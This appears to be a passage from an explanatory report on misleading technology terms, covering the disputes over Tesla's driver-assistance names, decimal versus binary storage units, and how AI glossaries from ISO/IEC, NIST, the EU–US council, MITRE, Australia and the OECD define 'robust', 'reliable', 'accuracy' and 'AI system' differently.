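The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. On December 16, 2025, the DMV accepted the findings but reduced the penalty. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) says the agency permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the term "Autopilot" before a sales suspension would begin. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend the licenses, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

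Tesla had sued the DMV a few days earlier to overturn the ruling and regain the right to use the old names. The court does not appear to have decided the case yet.

Customers have had less success than the regulator. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that on October 16, 2026, a US appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers bring their claims about self-driving as class actions. The order concerned whether they could sue as a group, not whether the advertising was misleading. The customers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

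Tesla renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe in October 2026 after Germany called the old name misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (Claims Journal, 2026) adds that the company made the change to help the system win approval there. In the United States, the system is still called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Researchers could repeat the telephone survey with both names to measure how much difference the European name makes.

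Printing "SAE level 2" on the car's web page would probably not have solved the problem. A shopper who knows only that the scale runs from 0 to 5 might think level 2 means the car does about 40% of the driving, or that it can drive itself on easy roads. "You must watch the road at all times" is less precise than J3016, but anyone can understand it. Safety engineers have a similar problem with buyers who believe a sensor can have a SIL of its own.

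An AI certificate could be correct and still have little effect for the same reason. Suppose the company with the hospital-referral model names it AutoTriage, but the certificate describes it as decision support and requires a nurse to review every letter in the routine group. The manager who bought the system may have read the certificate, but the nurses see only the name, every time they log in. After a few months without incident, they might stop reviewing the letters. A certifier could reduce this risk by treating the product's name as one of the claims it assesses.

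### Gigabytes and gibibytes

Computer memory comes in powers of two, and early engineers called 1,024 bytes a kilobyte because 1,024 is close to 1,000. Makers of hard drives mostly counted in thousands, as the metric system does. Both groups used the same words and sometimes mixed the two systems. The "1.44 MB" floppy disk held 1.44 × 1,000 × 1,024 bytes, which is not 1.44 megabytes under either definition.

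The IEC tried to end the confusion in the late 1990s by giving the binary units their own names. A gigabyte would always be 1,000,000,000 bytes, and 2³⁰ (1,073,741,824) bytes would be a gibibyte. The gap between the two systems grows with each larger unit.

| Decimal unit | Binary unit | How much larger the binary unit is |
|---|---|---|
| Kilobyte, 10³ bytes | Kibibyte, 2¹⁰ bytes | 2.4% |
| Megabyte, 10⁶ bytes | Mebibyte, 2²⁰ bytes | 4.9% |
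| Gigabyte, 10⁹ bytes | Gibibyte, 2³⁰ bytes | 7.4% |
| Terabyte, 10¹² bytes | Tebibyte, 2⁴⁰ bytes | 10.0% |

Drive makers already used "gigabyte" in the sense the IEC chose, which also happened to give them the bigger number to advertise. Microsoft's Windows went on counting in binary units while labeling them "GB". Someone who bought a 500 GB drive and plugged it into a Windows computer therefore saw a capacity of about 465 GB:

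500,000,000,000 / 1,073,741,824 ≈ 465.7

A buyer could reasonably feel cheated of 34 gigabytes, even though no bytes were missing. Apple switched its Mac operating system to decimal units in 2009, so the same drive shows as 500 GB on a Mac. Memory makers kept the binary meaning, so a laptop advertised with 16 GB of memory and a 512 GB drive uses "GB" in two senses on one label.

American buyers sued several manufacturers. Western Digital settled in 2006 by offering customers free backup software, and Seagate settled in 2007 by offering either software or a refund of 5% of the price. Both companies denied wrongdoing. In 2020, a federal judge in California dismissed a later case against SanDisk over its flash drives because the packaging stated that 1 GB meant 1,000,000,000 bytes.

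The SanDisk result seems fair, since the company used the official definition and printed it on the package. But few shoppers will divide the advertised capacity by 1.074 before buying, so the small print probably protected the seller more than it informed the buyer. The drive makers could not have solved the problem by themselves, because the mismatch appeared on the buyer's screen in software from another company, which had little to gain from changing it.

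Something similar could happen if a standards committee limited "robust" to messy inputs and coined a new word for resistance to attackers. Certifiers might adopt both words while some sellers kept using "robust" for either. The hospital could then find "robust" used for one test on a certificate and for another in a brochure. It would need another test, because a score for handling spelling mistakes can't be converted into a score for resisting attacks the way one kind of gigabyte can be converted into the other.

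## The AI glossaries in use today

Many AI glossaries define terms such as "robust". Standards bodies, governments and industry groups have published most of them since 2022, partly to stop people from using one word in several senses. The publishers used different methods, so a glossary that helps someone read a brochure may be little help to someone drafting a contract.

### Prescribing, collecting and mapping

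The traditional method is to prescribe a definition for each term. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), usually called ISO/IEC 22989, defines more than 100 terms this way. Unusually for an ISO standard, it is free. China's national AI vocabulary, GB/T 41867, also from 2022, uses the same method.

ISO/IEC 22989 is voluntary, but European rules have spread it widely. According to the Slovenian edition, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), CEN approved the text without changes as a European standard in June 2023. Standards bodies in CEN's member countries, which include the UK and Türkiye, then had to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Legislators don't have to follow the standard, so a country's law can still define "AI system" differently.

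A prescribed definition works well in a contract because a hospital can hold a company to it. NIST instead collected definitions from different sources. *The Language of Trustworthy AI* (Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023) reports that NIST's glossary grew from about 150 terms in May 2022 to roughly 500 that autumn. Each term can have up to five definitions, which the compilers took from standards, journals, textbooks, journalism and websites. They wanted to show readers a term's various meanings rather than choose one. By March 2023 the glossary had 511 defined terms, but only 218 (43%) had more than one definition.

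A collection like this helps a reader work out what an author might have meant, but it is much less useful for writing a certificate. If a term has five definitions, a seller who cites the glossary without saying which definition applies can later pick whichever is easiest to satisfy.

The third method is a crosswalk, a table that maps the terms of one document to those of another. Ward, Stanley and colleagues (2024) made one in *The AI Assurance Landscape* for MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government. They reviewed about 50 documents on AI assurance and focused on the ten most comprehensive. They separated concepts that the documents had combined and merged those that differed only in name. Their map has 66 assurance needs in 11 categories, and a table shows where each need appears in NIST's framework and in an earlier survey of AI principles.

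A buyer can use the table to find the parts of NIST's framework that bear on a supplier's claim. But a link in a crosswalk only means that two documents cover related subjects. The table links MITRE's "robust" to two of NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, "valid and reliable" and "secure and resilient". The laboratory's test with misspelled letters is some evidence for the first and almost none for the second. The table links "transparent" to four characteristics and "responsive" to none.

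Following links through several crosswalks is even riskier. Suppose a second table links "secure and resilient" to "resistance to attack" in a cybersecurity standard. A salesperson who follows both links could present the misspelling test as evidence that the model resists attackers, even though each link is reasonable by itself.

In May 2023, European and American experts published the first edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*. It covers 65 terms and prints the EU and US definitions side by side where both exist, followed by a final definition. The experts did not aim for complete harmonization, because the two legal systems sometimes need different definitions. They also left out terms that legislators were still debating.

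Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources publishes a list of 50 terms for its voluntary AI safety standard, and 21 of the entries credit ISO at least in part. The entry for "risk" gives three meanings: a combination of probability and consequences, the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the chance of harm. A company that says it manages risk "as defined by the Australian government" could therefore mean that it protects patients from harm or that it protects its own profits.

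| Glossary | Date | Terms | Method | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | 2022, corrected in 2025 | More than 100 | Prescribes | Voluntary; a national standard in CEN countries |
| ISO/IEC TS 5723 | 2022 | Trustworthiness and its characteristics | Prescribes, with several definitions for some words | Voluntary |
| GB/T 41867 (China) | 2022 | – | Prescribes | Recommended national standard |
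| NIST's glossary | 2023 | 511 | Collects | None |
| EU–US terminology | 2023 and 2024 | 65, then 78 | Compares, then chooses or merges | None |
| OECD definition of an AI system | 2019, revised in 2023 | 1 | Prescribes | Not binding, but the EU AI Act adapts it |
| MITRE's map | 2024 | 66 needs | Maps, with its own definitions | None |
| Australia's list | Undated | 50 | Borrows and adapts | Voluntary |

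Even the definitions of "assurance" differ between glossaries. Australia copied the UK government's definition of assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating trustworthiness. Ward and colleagues at MITRE define AI assurance as a process for discovering, assessing and managing risk. A company that fixed its model's faults and told nobody would be doing assurance under MITRE's definition, but not under the British one.

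### How "robustness" changed as people borrowed it

Long before anyone wrote an AI glossary, a 1990 IEEE standard defined robustness as the degree to which a system can function correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. A referral model that put every letter in the routine group would fail that definition because it doesn't function correctly to begin with. The same model could meet the two ISO/IEC definitions of 2022, which require only that a system maintain its level of performance.

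Later writers borrowed from these definitions and changed them.

| Source | What it shares with earlier definitions | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 25059 | "Any circumstances", as in ISO/IEC 22989 | "Functional correctness" replaces "performance" |
| NIST's framework | The wording of TS 5723 | Adds limiting harm in unexpected settings |
| EU–US terminology | The wording of TS 5723, plus an EU expert group's idea of social robustness | Drops the expert group's own description of technical robustness |
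| MITRE's map | Ideas from several frameworks | Makes robustness part of being "effective" |
| Australia's list | – | Has no entry for robustness, reliability or safety |

arc42, a website for software architects, explains the change in ISO/IEC 25059. To software engineers, "performance" usually means how fast and efficiently a program runs, while AI researchers use it for how well a system does its task. A software engineer could read "maintains its performance" as a promise that the referral model still answers within a second when a letter is full of mistakes.

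The EU–US entry for robustness changed the meaning most. The European Commission's expert group had divided robustness into a technical part, which it described only as being appropriate in a given context, and a social part, which requires the system to take account of its operating environment. The American side offered the definition from TS 5723. The final entry uses that wording for the technical part and keeps the European social part.

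A laboratory can test the technical half with misspelled letters, but testing the social half would require studying the hospital, for instance to find out whether nurses really read the routine letters. A test report that fully supports "robust" under TS 5723 therefore supports only part of the word's meaning in the EU–US terminology, which is easy to miss because both documents use the same word.

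The AI Alliance, an industry group, has a glossary of 26 terms that draws on NIST and the benchmark organization MLCommons. Its robustness entry, which cites no source, defines the term as how well a system keeps performing "within acceptable limits", or degrades gracefully, under stress. This informal wording avoids the fault in the 2022 ISO/IEC definitions, because a model that misses every urgent letter even when the spelling is perfect is not performing within acceptable limits.

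### What the European and American experts agreed on

Other entries in the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's first edition show how hard it is to merge definitions from different fields. For reliability, the American column gives an OECD definition about how close initial estimates are to later ones. That suits a statistics office revising its early figures for economic growth, but it has little to do with whether a machine fails.

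The experts chose the EU's definition instead, under which a reliable AI system behaves as expected "even for novel inputs". This is closer to everyday usage, but it includes what an electrical engineer would call robustness and doesn't specify a time period.

The entry for accuracy combined a definition from statistics, closeness to the true value, with a common one from machine learning, the fraction of predictions a model gets right. These can give opposite results. If a model predicts how long patients will wait for an appointment and is always exactly one day off, its predictions are very close to the truth, but the fraction it gets right is zero.

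The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council removed the fraction from the entry in its second edition, published in April 2024. That edition added 13 terms and amended 24, but robustness was not among them. The experts had asked for outside comments and received 34 contributions. Nobody commented on 24 of the original 65 terms, which the experts took as evidence of an emerging consensus.

That conclusion is doubtful because so few people responded. If each of the 34 contributions had discussed two terms picked at random, the expected number of terms without a comment would be:

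65 × (1 − 2/65)³⁴ ≈ 22

Real commenters don't choose terms at random, and some probably discussed more than two. But 24 terms could easily have drawn no comments because most commenters cared about only a few.

### Who uses the glossaries

ISO and IEC are the most consistent users of ISO/IEC 22989. Their standard for AI management systems and their draft standard on testing the robustness of neural networks both rely on it. In that draft, they also define "stability" as the ability to produce the same output when the input changes in specified ways. The laboratory measured this property when it counted letters that changed group. "Certified stable" would therefore be a more accurate slogan than "certified robust", although a hospital manager might take it to mean that the software doesn't crash.

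Government bodies borrow from the glossaries too, as NIST's framework and Australia's list show. *Summary of A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, advised the US Defense Department to adopt NIST's terms instead of writing its own, except for "responsible" and "traceable", which it considered specific to the department's mission. Using NIST's terms seems sensible, since a company that sells to both a civilian agency and the military would have fewer definitions to reconcile.

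The glossaries have had less influence on certificates. Of the six AI assurance schemes compared earlier, only ISO/IEC 42001 takes its definitions from one of the glossaries. The other five use criteria from the scheme's owner or its partners. Companies can also define their own terms in advertisements, as Pieces Technologies did with its "severe hallucination rate". No law requires sellers to use any of the glossaries, and a seller that cited a strict definition might look worse than a competitor that cited none.

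Official definitions can also settle an ambiguity in sellers' favor. Under the definitions in Australia's list and ISO/IEC's vocabulary, a company can audit itself. A buyer who consulted the list would at least know to ask who did the audit.

### The OECD's definition of an AI system

The OECD's definition of an AI system is probably the most successful entry in any of these glossaries. It describes a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. MITRE and the Australian government both use it, and the European and American experts added it to the second edition of their glossary.

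The EU AI Act modifies the OECD's definition of an AI system. The OECD adds that systems vary in their autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment. The Act includes both ideas in the definition itself, under which an AI system is designed to work with some degree of autonomy and "may" adapt after deployment. Because adaptation is optional, a referral model that never changes after the hospital installs it still counts as an AI system.

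The shared wording settled some questions about scope. The OECD's 2019 version referred to "human-defined objectives" and did not list content among the outputs. The 2023 revision allows explicit or implicit objectives and includes content, so it plainly covers chatbots and image generators. It also covers a model that has learned a goal nobody wrote down. For example, a referral model trained on the clerks' past decisions might favor letters with an alarmed tone, although nobody specified this preference.

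SIST's edition of ISO/IEC 22989 still refers to human-defined objectives, so a Slovenian company can have one definition of an AI system in its national standard and another in the law it must obey. Australia's list takes "artificial intelligence" from ISO, which defines it as the research and development of AI systems, and "AI system" from the OECD. Combining definitions from different sources causes little trouble here, but it once led the ISO/IEC committee to define safety in a way that could include sales targets.

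The OECD's definition does not define "infer". The EU's definition covers the referral model but not the simple program that sends every letter containing "coughing blood" to a nurse, because that program follows a rule that a person wrote. A scoring formula that a statistician fitted to old records is harder to classify. The European Commission issued non-binding guidelines on such borderline cases in February 2025, but the EU's courts make the final decision.

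Lawmakers had a strong reason to agree on this term, because a company that sells in several countries needs to know which of its products each country's AI law covers. They could also define it without agreeing on any test of quality. The hospital can use the definition to determine that the referral model is an AI system, but not whether the model is good. Agreeing on "robust" would be much harder, since people would also have to decide which changes a system should withstand and how well.

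### Unfinished projects

In November 2024 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) promised a Terminology Tool for Responsible AI. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (DSIT, 2024) said the tool would define key terms used in the UK and other jurisdictions and explain how they relate. DSIT had begun work on it with NIST and the UK's National Physical Laboratory, starting with British and American terms, and hoped it would eventually become a global reference.

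DSIT thought it unlikely that everyone would adopt standardized language soon, so it planned a tool to help people translate between terms in the meantime. This would have suited the business leaders it surveyed, whose preferred terms varied by industry. People in recruitment were more familiar with "ethical AI", for example, while those working on self-driving vehicles more often used "trustworthy AI" or "responsible AI". It is unclear whether DSIT ever finished the tool.

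The future of the EU–US project is also uncertain. No third edition appears to have followed the second, from April 2024, and it is unclear whether the experts still meet. NIST's *Glossary* page describes its collection as a beta version in a spreadsheet and says a final release will come later.

The working group that maintains the guide to measurement uncertainty held a workshop on AI in November 2025, with a round-table discussion and four talks by experts from national metrology institutes. According to JCGM's minutes, one of the main conclusions was that metrology and AI need a shared AI terminology. The group also thought metrological principles could help assure the quality of AI data and results.

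"Accuracy" would be a good first term for the two fields to define jointly. AI developers report it as a percentage, while the metrology vocabulary gives it no numerical value. The fields are already connected through ISO and IEC, which belong to the metrology committee and run the committee that wrote ISO/IEC 22989. But a joint definition would probably take years, since metrologists have not yet agreed on how to define uncertainty.

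### Whether it is too early to fix the terms

Some researchers worry that a standard vocabulary would freeze ideas that are still developing. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) raise this concern in *AI Security Priorities*, though they also recommend clearer terms. Their agenda, published in July 2026, draws on the views of more than 20 experts. A standard taxonomy ranked ninth for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance, which suggests that the experts saw it as a fairly cheap improvement but not an urgent one.

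Gekker and colleagues point out that "AI security" can mean either protecting AI systems from hackers or the effect of AI on national security, and that "alignment" can mean alignment with one user's wishes or with society's values. They distinguish misunderstandings, which a definition can clear up, from disagreements about goals or assumptions, which people should document and leave open. They warn that standardizing too early can suppress useful differences in approach.

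The recent history of ISO/IEC 22989 gives this worry some support. The standard came out in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT, and did not define "large language model" or "prompt". ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), a draft amendment on generative AI, would define both, along with 15 other terms. Voting ended in November 2025, but publication is planned for March 2027. The EU–US terminology had an entry for large language models in 2023, so the international standard will be almost four years behind.

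The draft has some awkward definitions. It defines a token as a unit of content that a model treats as "semantically meaningful", but many tokens are fragments of words with no obvious meaning. It defines "transformer" twice, first as a network that uses a mechanism called self-attention and then as one that has both an encoder and a decoder. Most chatbots run on models with only a decoder, which fit the first definition but not the second.

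A more serious example is the draft's description of "safety alignment" as a subset of AI alignment. Khlaaf wants to keep safety and alignment apart, while other researchers treat alignment as one part of making AI safe. Neither side would accept a passage that seems to place safety work inside alignment, and a committee vote won't settle who is right. The researchers could go on arguing, but a certifier or civil servant who looked up the terms might not learn of the dispute.

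Australia's definition of a foundation model requires at least "tens of billions of parameters", a figure taken from a 2023 US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. A size limit made some sense in the order, which dealt with powerful models that could threaten security. It works badly in a general definition because it excludes Llama 3.1 8B, which has about eight billion parameters and can do a wide range of tasks. The ISO/IEC draft has no minimum size and would include Llama 3.1 8B.

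These examples mostly concern AI techniques or ideas that researchers are still debating. The case for waiting is much weaker for "reliability", because engineers settled on its meaning long before language models existed. The hospital can count the urgent letters in the routine group each week whether the company uses a transformer or clerks. Robustness falls in between. People may never finish listing the changes an AI system should withstand, but a certificate only has to specify the ones its laboratory tested.

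Waiting is also a problem, because sellers will keep using the words in the meantime. A definition can be useful before it is final. Metrologists published their first vocabulary in 1984 and have revised it several times since.

Gekker and colleagues suggest a living glossary, similar to Wikipedia, with examples, common confusions and competing definitions. They also propose testing whether people understand the entries. The publishers of the existing glossaries mostly consulted experts or, in MITRE's case, tried out the material with stakeholders. Neither MITRE nor the EU–US group reports checking whether an ordinary buyer could interpret a product claim correctly after reading an entry.

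A living glossary could keep up with new techniques far better than a standard that takes years to amend, but a certificate that cites one can become misleading when a definition changes. Suppose a laboratory certifies the referral model as robust in 2027, and the glossary's editors add resistance to attackers to their definition a year later. A hospital that looks up the word in 2029 would conclude that the laboratory had tested for attacks. The laboratory could prevent this by printing on the certificate the definition it used and the date of the entry.
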